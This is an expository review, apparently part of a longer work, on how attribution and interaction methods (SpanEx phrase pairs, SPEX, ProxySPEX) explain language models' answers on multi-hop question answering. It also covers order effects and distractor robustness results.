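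Language models still have this problem, in different forms. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested eight decoder-only models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MuSiQue, a dataset that builds multi-step questions by chaining simpler ones. In the fine-tuned models, placing the needed documents in the reverse of the order in which the reasoning uses them lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 points compared with the dataset's original order. In models that they only prompted, order had no consistent effect. These results are averages, so they could hide many individual answers that changed in opposite directions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also reports lower scores on multilingual two-step questions when the second document comes before the first.

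Absolute position seems to matter more. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of which were needed for the answer, and varied the positions of those two. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B got 29.7% of questions right when both were in the first third of the text and 18.7% when both were in the middle third. With one in the first third and one in the middle, it got 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect.

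Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both were in the last third, so the models had apparently overlooked them. Qwen3-8B mostly avoided this problem when it reasoned at length before answering. Zhang and colleagues did not test models above 32 billion parameters.

Comparing attention across several orders of the same text may still reveal something about order. Huang and colleagues found that the highest attention weight on any document tends to be larger when the answer is correct. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on several orders of each question's documents and kept the answer from the order with the highest such weight, which raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. But this method requires running the model on the changed inputs, which Ye and colleagues wanted explanations to make unnecessary.

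### Do current models still skip the clause?

Large language models are harder to mislead than RoBERTa was, and a loosely related sentence is probably no longer enough to mislead them. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tried an older attack that adds paragraphs worded like the question. The attack had worked well against models fine-tuned on HotpotQA, but Llama-2-70B's F1 score rose slightly under it, from 53.9 to 54.6.

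They then wrote complete false chains. For the hockey question, one fake paragraph says that the Maineiacs played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another says that this arena holds 4,500 spectators. To avoid the wrong answer, a model has to take into account that the question asks about home games. GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 77.2 to 52.7, and GPT-4 lost 14 points when the text contained four fake paragraphs. Following such a chain is a subtler error than ignoring the clause, because the model may have matched every word of the clause but one. But GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the fake paragraphs did not form a chain, so following the wrong chain can't fully explain the drop in its score.

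By September 2026, these false chains had lost much of their effect. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 of these questions, and each got 87% to 88% right.

Yet the same models often didn't need all the evidence. On ordinary HotpotQA questions that they had answered correctly, removing the supporting sentences from one article prevented a correct answer only 16.6% of the time. When the text included the false chains, removing one piece of evidence did so 48.9% of the time. The two samples contain different questions, but the figures fit the idea that models skip a step when only one answer is available and use more of the evidence when there are competing answers. Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized some of the facts, which come from Wikipedia. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure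 does not show whether a model used a given fact internally.

To make memorized facts less useful to the models, the researchers rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with fictional names and, for every step, added a complete set of facts leading to a wrong answer. In one example, the question depends on a manuscript by a man's son, and the text also describes a manuscript by his nephew. The three models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, and removing one piece of evidence now prevented the right answer 94.4% of the time. Between 64% and 70% of the models' wrong answers exactly matched one of the planted answers.

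A smaller experiment with 73 questions measured the effect of the false paths separately from the other changes. Adding false paths to the rebuilt text lowered the three models' average accuracy from 93.0% to 82.8%. For six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 19.5%. The newer models do much better but still confuse similar entities.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) also found that false chains had a modest effect on a fairly strong model, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In their example of the original shortcut, a model was asked for the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace and answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph about a city in that county. When they asked where Dismore was born, it said the question was unanswerable.

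None of these studies checked whether attributions could have predicted the errors. Repeating the bridge test with one loosely related sentence per question would probably tell us little, because a current model would rarely change its answer. The rebuilt MuSiQue questions are more promising because each of the three models chose a planted answer on 11% to 20% of them, or roughly 90 to 160 errors per model, compared with 28 changed answers in the original test. The explanations would have to be computed from the text before the false paths were added, and attention attribution would need access to the model's internals, which rules out Gemini.

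## Words, word pairs and phrase pairs compared on sentence-pair tasks

Every pairwise score in Ye and colleagues' tests is for two single tokens. To see that a model linked "what government position" to "United States Ambassador", a reader has to combine as many as nine links between tokens. Phrases may be a better unit, because a token often means little on its own. *SelfElicit* (2025), which marks useful evidence in a text to help a model answer, gives an example in which the year "2002" is split into the tokens "200" and "2", and only "200" is marked. On HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets, marking whole sentences worked better than marking tokens.

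Highlighting whole words can mislead too. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives a negative film review where several methods highlight "positive" or a word near it, which can fail to show that the phrase is "very little positive". Pairing tokens doesn't necessarily help. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a claim about the Rodney King riots. A token pair might link "USA" to "California", while a phrase pair links "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", the match a reader would want to check.

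Phrases have the drawback of including words that don't affect the prediction. The main comparison of single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs used two tasks in which a model compares two texts, and neither is question answering. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide.

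### Phrases that people connect

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduced SpanEx, a set of 7,071 SNLI and FEVER examples in which three annotators each marked related phrases. For the contradictory sentences "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", annotators first connect the longest phrases that are clearly related, "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". They then connect the shortest related phrases inside them, such as "running" with "walking". They also label whether the phrases in each pair have the same meaning, have opposite meanings, or differ in that one is more general than the other.

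The SpanEx annotators saw the correct answer, and examples labelled as contradictions were sent back for correction if they had no pair of opposites. The annotations therefore record what would justify the correct answer, so a match with them is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

Annotators often disagreed about where a phrase begins and ends. Of the longer pairs in SNLI, 52% came from only one annotator and 24% from all three. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues treated two pairs as the same if the phrases on each side shared at least one token, the share marked by all three annotators rose to 65%.

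To test whether models use these phrases, the study removed them from the input of six BERT and RoBERTa models and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell per removed token. For contradictions in SNLI, the drop was 0.215 for the shortest opposites, 0.088 for the longer ones and 0.043 for random phrases. On FEVER, removing the longer annotated phrases mostly had less effect than removing the comparison phrases, probably because the annotated phrases contain many unneeded words.

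### From token links to phrase pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also proposed a way to extract phrase pairs from a model without annotations. They take the last-layer attention head that contributes most to the prediction and keep only its links between the two texts. Any other pairwise score would work in place of attention. They then apply the Louvain algorithm, a method for finding communities in large networks that Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008.

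Suppose every link between "Two women" and "Two men" has a weight of 4, and so does every link between "are running" and "are walking". The other eight links have a weight of 1. The weights of all 16 links add up to 40, and the weights of each word's links add up to 10.

The algorithm starts with each word in its own group. It moves a word into another group if the word's links to that group weigh more than expected by chance. The weight expected by chance is the word's total link weight times the group's total, divided by twice the weight of all links. Suppose one group already contains "Two", "women" and "men". The "Two" from the second sentence has links to this group weighing 4 + 4 = 8, above the chance level of 10 × 30 / 80 = 3.75, so it joins. "Walking" has links to the enlarged group weighing only 1 + 1 = 2, below the chance level of 10 × 40 / 80 = 5, so it stays out.

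The algorithm ends with two groups. Neighbouring words from the same sentence form a phrase, so "Two women" is paired with "Two men" and "are running" with "are walking", as annotators would mark them. Words in a group that aren't neighbours become separate phrases, and the algorithm pairs each one with every phrase from the other text.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues score a phrase pair by adding up the token links inside it, which favours long phrases. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) avoids this for whole sentences by averaging over all token pairs between two sentences. It doesn't need to find boundaries because the sentence boundaries are already known.

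With real attention weights, the method correctly paired "One tan girl" with "a boy" and "ocean waves" with "beach", but it also paired "feeling" with "is". Ray Choudhury and colleagues count "hand" with "together" as another error, from two sentences about a couple walking hand in hand. This seems harsh, since the model may well have used "hand in hand" and the algorithm may have cut the phrase short. A strange pair can also be accurate if the model relies on strange cues.

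### Giving each explanation the same number of tokens

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared the three units on SNLI and FEVER, using BERT and BART, a transformer that also has a component for generating text. They started from three base techniques, each with a version for single tokens and one for pairs:

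| Base technique | Single tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | SHAP | Bivariate Shapley |
| Attention | Attention weights | Attention weights between the two texts |
| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise attention attribution |

The Louvain algorithm turned each set of token pairs into phrase pairs. With two models and two datasets, this makes 12 cases for comparing the units.

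Bivariate Shapley scores each token in a pair with the usual Shapley weights, but counts only the sets that already contain the other token. It then averages the two scores. For the two facts in the Iron Maiden question, it gives 0.5 in the comparing model, 0 in the shortcut model and 0.25 if each fact independently adds 0.5. It distinguishes the three models, but it isn't a strict interaction measure, which would give 0 for independent effects.

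Comparing three phrase pairs with three tokens would be unfair because the phrase pairs cover much more of a sentence. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top phrase pairs, then select top single tokens or top token pairs until they reach the same number. If the top phrase pair is "Two women" with "Two men", the other explanations also get four tokens. A random baseline gets the same number on average.

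This makes the comparison fairer, but in tests that remove or keep tokens, it also reduces every explanation to a set of tokens. As in the yes/no test, it no longer matters which tokens are paired. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Removing the explanation, or keeping nothing else

Comprehensiveness is how often the model's prediction changes when the tokens in the explanation are masked. Sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when all other tokens are masked. Sun and colleagues compute both for increasing numbers of top-ranked explanations and average the results.

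The two measures can conflict even when the explanation is good. "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking" in two ways, and either is enough. An explanation consisting of "Two women" and "Two men" is therefore sufficient, but it isn't comprehensive, because the model can still use "running" and "walking" when those words are removed. If a model needs two facts and the explanation includes only one, the explanation is comprehensive but not sufficient. A low score on one measure may therefore reflect the input more than the explanation.

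Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven of the 12 cases and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs were never the best, although they always beat the random baseline. One would expect this if unimportant words in the phrases take up part of a fixed number of tokens.

Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency scores in seven cases and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues attribute the phrase pairs' results to the coherence of phrases. But a coherent phrase among mask symbols is closer to normal input than scattered words are, so the model may handle it better whether or not it relied on that phrase in the full text. On FEVER, which has longer texts, single tokens consistently beat random tokens, but token pairs and phrase pairs struggled to do so.

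The study also describes sufficiency inconsistently. Its formula counts unchanged predictions, so higher is better, but its chart captions say lower is better. An appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which would fit the captions. The conclusion is the same either way, as long as the count of seven wins uses the right direction.

### Agreement with annotators

Sun and colleagues used SpanEx to measure how well explanations agree with human annotations. Their metric, mean average precision, is high when an explanation ranks the annotated items near the top. The best result for whole pairs was 57.40%, for phrase pairs built from BERT's attention weights on SNLI. The corresponding token pairs got 37.02%. In the same setting, random phrase pairs got 33.82% and random token pairs 23.42%. Phrase pairs beat token pairs in all 12 cases, though partly because people also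 annotated phrases.

The advantage mostly disappears when the measure depends only on which tokens the explanation contains. On this measure, the same phrase pairs scored 78.26%, against 76.96% for the random baseline and 79.60% for token pairs. With BART on SNLI, the best phrase pairs reached 82.76% and the best token pairs 86.06%. Single tokens did worse than their random baseline in 10 of the 12 cases.

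Sun and colleagues also measured complexity, defined as the entropy of the scores. Four equal scores have an entropy of 1.39, but if one score makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Single tokens and phrase pairs had similar entropy, and token pairs usually had more. Low entropy means that a few items stand out, which may make an explanation easier to read but doesn't make those items meaningful.

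### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is the measure closest to testing whether explanations predict a model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues trained a second model, with the same architecture, to reproduce the first model's predictions. They trained one version on the plain input and others on inputs in which symbols mark the explanation's tokens and show which ones belong together. The explanation's score is the gain in F1 over the plain version. This test preserves the pairing between tokens, unlike the tests that remove or keep tokens.

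Sun and colleagues report that phrase pairs were best in nine of the 12 cases, although their tables seem to show ten. The largest gain from phrase pairs was 7.9 points, but single tokens gained 8.3 in the same case. Averaging the gains over both models and both datasets gives a clearer picture:

| Base technique | Single tokens | Token pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
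| Attention | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| All three | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Pairing tokens did not help on average, but grouping them into phrases did. Single tokens scored with SHAP still did about as well as the best phrase pairs, so the choice of base technique matters as much as the unit. The format of the explanation also matters. When Sun and colleagues listed the explanation after the input instead of marking it with symbols, phrase pairs were best in eight cases, but in only two of the six with BERT.

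This test is easier than predicting how a model responds to edits, because the second model gets an explanation of the same prediction it has to reproduce. Sun and colleagues argue that marking words adds no information to the input. But the choice of words depends on the first model's prediction, so it can reveal that prediction. If the symbols surround "Two women" and "Two men", the second model can reasonably guess that the first predicted a contradiction. The gains show that the marks are informative about the prediction, but not that they would help anyone predict how the model responds when "women" is changed to "men".

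### Best on yes/no questions, below random here

Token pairs from layer-wise attention attribution mostly did worse than random tokens on comprehensiveness. But the same method got 84% on the yes/no comparison questions, the highest of any method. Both results can be right because the tests use the scores differently.

The yes/no test compares the scores of marked property words across questions, whereas comprehensiveness depends on how the method ranks pairs within one example. Suppose a full stop always scores 0.9, while a property word scores 0.8 if the model uses it and 0.2 if it doesn't. Comparing the property word's scores across examples would give perfect predictions. Within each example, however, the full stop would rank first, and masking it would change nothing. This is only a possible explanation, but Sun and colleagues do mention that explanations sometimes emphasise prepositions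 and other words with little meaning.

The studies also changed the text in different ways, with Ye and colleagues swapping in real words and Sun and colleagues inserting mask symbols. Masking a few random words in a short SNLI sentence will often remove something important, so the random baseline is probably hard to beat.

The models and tasks also differ, so the poor result doesn't invalidate the good one. Given the poor result, layer-wise scores may still be informative about words that someone already suspects are important, but a list of the highest-scoring pairs is a less reliable guide to what the model used.

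### What carries over to question answering

The comparison of words, word pairs and phrase pairs probably transfers to reading comprehension better than the scores do. Reading comprehension also requires a model to relate two texts, the question and the passage, and long phrases will include unneeded words there too. The FEVER results are more relevant than the SNLI results because FEVER's texts are longer, and they are less favourable to phrase pairs.

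A more serious gap is that all the pairs connect one text with the other. In the Iron Maiden question, the model has to compare two countries that are both in the context, and pairs between question and context leave out the link between those countries. SpanEx doesn't cover this situation either, because Ray Choudhury and colleagues dropped the FEVER claims with several evidence sentences (16.8% of the total) to avoid annotating links between those sentences. They leave question answering to future work.

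An experiment by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, suggests that this gap matters. They used the three units to guide models in writing explanations of their own predictions. To test the explanations, they inserted random adjectives into the input. If the prediction changed but the new explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted it as unfaithful. These are the shares of unfaithful examples for T5, a text-generating transformer:

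| Guidance | SNLI with written explanations | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 69.0% |
| Single tokens | 11.1% | 57.5% |
| Token pairs | 11.0% | 76.9% |
| Phrase pairs | 10.1% | 76.4% |

On SNLI, the differences between the three units are within the variation between training runs. On ComVE, which asks which of two statements goes against common sense, single tokens did far better than pairs, and pairs did worse than no guidance. Yuan and colleagues point out that the first part of the input is always the same question, so links to it are uninformative. The links between the two statements should matter, but the method never scores them if both statements are in the second part.

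In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) extract phrase pairs between a claim and each of two pieces of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the model under study then uses the top three pairs to explain in words why it is uncertain. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B.

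They inserted random words here too, and checked whether the explanations were more likely to include the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. The correlation was between −0.03 and −0.13 without phrase pairs and between 0.005 and 0.089 with them, which is an improvement but still weak. Some of the extracted phrases were fragments. The study didn't test single tokens, so it doesn't show that phrases caused the improvement.

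Sun's thesis reprints the 2024 study without scientific changes and includes no newer comparison of the three units. It does include a newer test that is closer to reading comprehension, though only for single tokens. Five language models answered factual questions from supplied texts, some of which contradicted what the models had learned in training. The test measured whether explanations could identify the text an answer came from. Gradient-based scores did this poorly. MechLight, which traces the signal from specific attention heads back to input tokens, did best in most cases. The position of the relevant text and the length of the input affected all the methods.

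## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding interactions among hundreds of sentences

Phrase pairs connect one text with another, but the facts behind an answer are often all in the context, and there can be more than two of them. Methods such as Faith-Shap fit a score to every group of sentences up to a chosen size, so the computation quickly becomes impractical as that size grows. A context of 100 sentences, about the length of the longer HotpotQA contexts, contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five.

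*SPEX* (Justin Singh Kang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups of sentences have a large effect, and designs the masked texts so that these groups can be identified from the model's outputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer model runs because it fits decision trees to the outputs. Both methods need only the model's output probabilities. In the published experiments, they can predict a model's output on randomly masked text better than methods that give each sentence a single score. There is much less evidence on how well they predict the effects of realistic edits.

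### The output as a sum of parities

For a HotpotQA question, SPEX treats each sentence of the context as one input. It masks sentences by replacing them with a symbol for unknown words, then records how probable the model's original answer still is. It never masks the question, so the explanation can show that two facts jointly affect the answer but not which question words they relate to.

The value function v(S) has a value for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets S of unmasked sentences. Any such function equals a sum of parity terms, also known as its Fourier form:

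v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), summed over every group T.

A term adds F(T) if the text contains an even number of the group's sentences, and subtracts F(T) if the number is odd. For the two facts in the Iron Maiden question, the terms are:

| Group T | F(T), both facts needed | F(T), either fact enough |
|---|---|---|
| No facts (constant) | +1/4 | +3/4 |
| Iron Maiden's country | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| AC/DC's country | −1/4 | −1/4 |
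| Both | +1/4 | −1/4 |

When the text contains both facts, each single-fact term has an odd count, so its −1/4 becomes +1/4, and the comparing model's four terms add up to 1. When the text contains only one fact, two terms are positive and two are negative, so they add up to 0. The pair term is the interaction divided by four, so its sign differs between the two models. The single-fact terms are the same in both models, as the Shapley values were.

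Parity terms are harder to interpret than a statement like "both facts together add 1". Kang and colleagues use them because small random variations in the model's output stay small in parity terms but can grow in Möbius coefficients. After SPEX finds the large terms, it can convert them into Möbius coefficients, Shapley values or most of the interaction indices in use.

### Finding the large terms

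SPEX relies on most parity terms being close to zero (sparsity) and on the large terms mostly belonging to small groups. For HotpotQA texts with 64 to 127 sentences, its explanations contained 73 terms on average.

SPEX chooses its masks as if each sentence were connected to a random subset of the same eight switches. A sentence stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on. Eight switches have 256 settings, which gives 256 masked texts. A standard transform turns the model's 256 outputs into 256 bins, each containing the sum of the terms for a different collection of groups. If 73 large terms fall into the 256 bins at random, about three quarters of them will be the only large term in their bin.

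To find which group a large term belongs to, SPEX then flips a set of sentences in all 256 texts, restoring those that were masked and masking those that weren't. The term keeps its size, but its sign changes if the group contains an odd number of the flipped sentences, so each round of flips gives one bit of information about the group.

Suppose there are seven sentences, and the large term belongs to sentence 5 alone. SPEX could flip sentences 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the first round, 2, 3, 6 and 7 in the second, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the third. The term's sign changes in the first and third rounds but not in the second, and sentence 5 is the only one flipped in exactly those two rounds.

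Larger groups need more rounds, and small terms in the same bin can produce a wrong sign. SPEX therefore takes its flip patterns from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With Kang and colleagues' settings, basic decoding works whenever the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can identify a group of three sentences even if two signs are wrong.

SPEX does this with three separate random wirings. Each time it identifies a term, it subtracts the term from the matching bin in every wiring, which may leave another large term alone in its bin. It continues until it can't decode any more terms. For 100 sentences, it uses 40 flip patterns plus the unflipped texts, for a total of 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 model runs.

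### Reading interactions off decision trees

ProxySPEX masks sentences at random and fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs. Each tree branches repeatedly on conditions such as whether sentence 12 is in the text, and each path through the tree ends in a number. The prediction is the sum of these numbers over hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

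A tree's parity terms can be calculated exactly from its structure. For the comparing model, a tree might first test whether the text gives Iron Maiden's country. If it doesn't, the output is 0. If it does, the tree tests whether the text gives AC/DC's country, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation works from the bottom test up. At each test, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that fact, and half their difference, absent minus present, gives the terms with it. The lower test gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for AC/DC's country. Combining these with the first test's other branch, which is 0, gives +1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for each country alone and +1/4 for the pair, the same four terms as in the table.

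ProxySPEX adds up the terms of all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews and image captions. ProxySPEX can then refit their sizes to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

A tree is built one question at a time, so a group is easiest to find when smaller parts of it also have large terms. Butler and colleagues call this pattern hierarchy. For each group with one of the largest terms, they removed each member in turn and measured the share of the resulting groups whose terms were also among the largest. The average share was consistently above 80% on a film-review task and an image-captioning task, but they did not measure it on question answering.

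This finding helps explain why trees work well here, but it doesn't show that a model builds its answer from smaller conclusions. In the comparing model, neither fact has any effect without the other, yet each single term is as large as the pair term. If an answer requires five facts together, all 32 parity terms have the same size, so the hierarchy is perfect even though no smaller group has any effect by itself.

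Butler and colleagues also made artificial functions on which the trees did poorly. These functions contained parity terms for groups of five inputs and no smaller terms, so adding any one of the five can raise or lower the output, depending on whether the number already present is odd or even. Sentences in a text are unlikely to affect a model's output this way.

The main advantage of ProxySPEX is that it needs fewer model runs:

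| Method, for 100 sentences | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Removing one sentence at a time | 101 |
| ArchDetect, pairs only | 10,102 |
| SPEX with 16 bins per wiring | 1,968 |
| SPEX with 64 bins per wiring | 7,872 |
| SPEX with 256 bins per wiring | 31,488 |
| ProxySPEX, range of budgets tested | 1,329 to 5,315 |

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs and report that ProxySPEX is equally accurate with about a tenth as many. They demonstrated this tenfold reduction on film reviews and image captions. Running time fell less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

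### Results on HotpotQA and DROP

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs). DROP is a 2019 reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require operations such as adding, counting or sorting facts from a paragraph. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and single words for DROP. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, stored at reduced precision.

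They measured how well each explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per question:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average output scores 0. The baselines included Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every mask the same weight, and Faith-Banzhaf, the version of Faith-Shap with equal weights. These are the scores with 256 bins:

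| Dataset and number of inputs | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Best Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – |
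| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – |

SPEX beat every per-input method in all nine rows. Its lead was 0.10 on the longest HotpotQA texts and between 0.04 and 0.29 on DROP. Faith-Banzhaf did slightly better than SPEX on two of the sets of shorter HotpotQA texts, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many groups of inputs to list.

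Shapley values aren't designed to predict the output for half-masked texts, so SHAP's negative scores look worse than they are. LIME and Banzhaf values are the fairer comparison.

Butler and colleagues then compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each sentence one weight, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They used 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP questions with 256 to 512 words. Averaged over these two datasets plus film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's, depending on the number of runs. With more runs, LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve. It isn't clear which language model produced the question-answering results. According to the main text, it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but according to the appendix, both used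 the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments.

In the same experiments, SPEX could compete with LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Kang and colleagues that SPEX often beats linear methods even with few runs. The number of bins probably explains much of the discrepancy. For 100 sentences, the ProxySPEX comparison used at most 5,315 runs, enough for 32 bins per wiring. With 73 large terms, each bin would contain more than two on average, and SPEX can't easily decode a bin with several large terms. LASSO has no such threshold, and either it or ProxySPEX is probably a better choice than SPEX when only a few thousand runs are possible.

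### What R² measures

Finding interactions does raise R². The variance of a model's output over random masks is the sum of the squared coefficients of its non-constant parity terms. In the comparing model, three of these terms have equal size and a linear explanation can represent only two of them, so its R² is at most 2/3. If three facts are all necessary, the limit falls to 3/7, or about 0.43.

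These limits also show that an explanation can have a fairly good R² and still completely fail to describe how the facts combine. A linear explanation can reach an R² of 2/3 and still, like the Shapley values, give each fact the same weight in the comparing model as in the shortcut model. So LIME's R² of 0.53 on long HotpotQA texts doesn't mean that the model treats the facts as roughly independent.

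A bigger limitation is that the test uses randomly masked texts. If each of 100 sentences has a 50% chance of being kept, about 95% of the masked texts contain between 40 and 60 of them. The chance that 90 or more remain is around 1 in 10¹⁷. An explanation could therefore predict the outputs on nearly complete texts badly without noticeably lowering its R².

Masking sentences is less harmful than masking words because the remaining sentences still read normally. In the DROP experiments, about half the words are masked at random, and it is often unclear what anyone could conclude from the rest. The objection that Archipelago's group scores rely on unnatural inputs therefore applies here too. Masking also can't show what a model does when "American" becomes "English", the kind of edit that Ye and colleagues tested.

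In a second test, which stays closer to the original text, the researchers used each explanation to choose the few inputs whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. Interactions can affect this choice. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, which adds 1 to the output if either is present, and a third sentence independently adds 0.4. A linear explanation gives the repeated sentences 0.5 each, so the researchers would remove one of them first, and the output wouldn't change. An explanation with a term for the pair correctly ranks the third sentence first.

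In the original study, SPEX beat the per-input methods on this test, and it also beat the other interaction methods on HotpotQA and DROP examples of 32 to 63 units. Butler and colleagues report that removing the inputs ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by linear methods. But with their largest budget, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews, not on HotpotQA or DROP. These results are more relevant to real use than R² because most of the text can stay in place, but they show the effect of deleting text, not of changing facts.

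### Did SPEX find the right sentences together?

HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest groups from each explanation, calculated the share of annotated sentences in each group and averaged the ten shares. This average, the recovery rate, was higher for SPEX than for Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of runs tested. The two baselines scored groups of up to three sentences.

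An explanation can get a perfect score without finding the annotated sentences as a group. Suppose the answer needs sentences A and B, and X is irrelevant. If an explanation's top two groups are A alone and B alone, both shares are 1, so the average is 1 even though the explanation identified no interaction. If the top two are "A and B" and "A and X", the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the average is only 0.75 even though the explanation found the joint evidence.

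The comparison also leaves out per-sentence methods, which could do very well on this score, so it can't show that interactions help find the evidence. And since the score measures agreement with people, it tests plausibility and not faithfulness.

One example does show a joint group. In a HotpotQA text with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences that people had marked. Such a text has 341,376 possible groups of three, so this match is very unlikely to be luck. Still, this is a single example that the researchers chose to display, and it compares the group only with other groups of three, so single sentences or pairs could have had larger terms.

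The parity term for a group of three sentences also can't show how the model combined them. It is −1/8 whether the answer needs all three facts or any one of them is enough. For a pair, the sign of the term separates these two cases. For a group of three, one has to look at the pair terms inside the group, which are +1/8 if all three facts are needed and −1/8 if any one is enough. Three sentences with different facts are unlikely to be interchangeable, so the more natural reading here is that all three are needed, but this is inferred from the text rather than the score.

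### A realistic edit to a puzzle

The test closest to a realistic one uses a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and pulling a lever might strain your muscles, so the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered "False" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggested that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

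Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, followed this up by replacing words with synonyms. Changing "trolley", which had the top per-word scores, to words such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. When they replaced all four words in the interaction, the failure rate dropped to nearly zero, and the edited puzzle was still normal English.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because one edit changes four words and the other changes two. Replacing SHAP's four most negative words, or only "pulling" and "lever", would have shown whether the interaction itself was informative. One puzzle also can't establish a general advantage. But the procedure is sound and would work equally well on the yes/no comparison questions.

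### Criticism from a co-author

Bin Yu, who co-wrote the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers, has since criticised the evidence for SPEX. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades several explanation methods on five levels of evidence. SPEX got "partial" on three levels and "unaddressed" on the other two. One of those two concerns whether explanations are stable and have a clear meaning for their users, and the other concerns whether acting on them leads to confirmed results.

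They object that the HotpotQA annotations are a flat set, while SPEX returns groups with a logical structure, so an overlap between the two gives little evidence about that structure. They describe the annotations as sets of words, and although HotpotQA's annotators actually marked sentences, the objection still holds. They also note that the researchers tested SPEX on only a few datasets and did not use it to improve a model's reasoning. The synonym test is perhaps a small step toward such an improvement, although it fixed the puzzle without changing the model.

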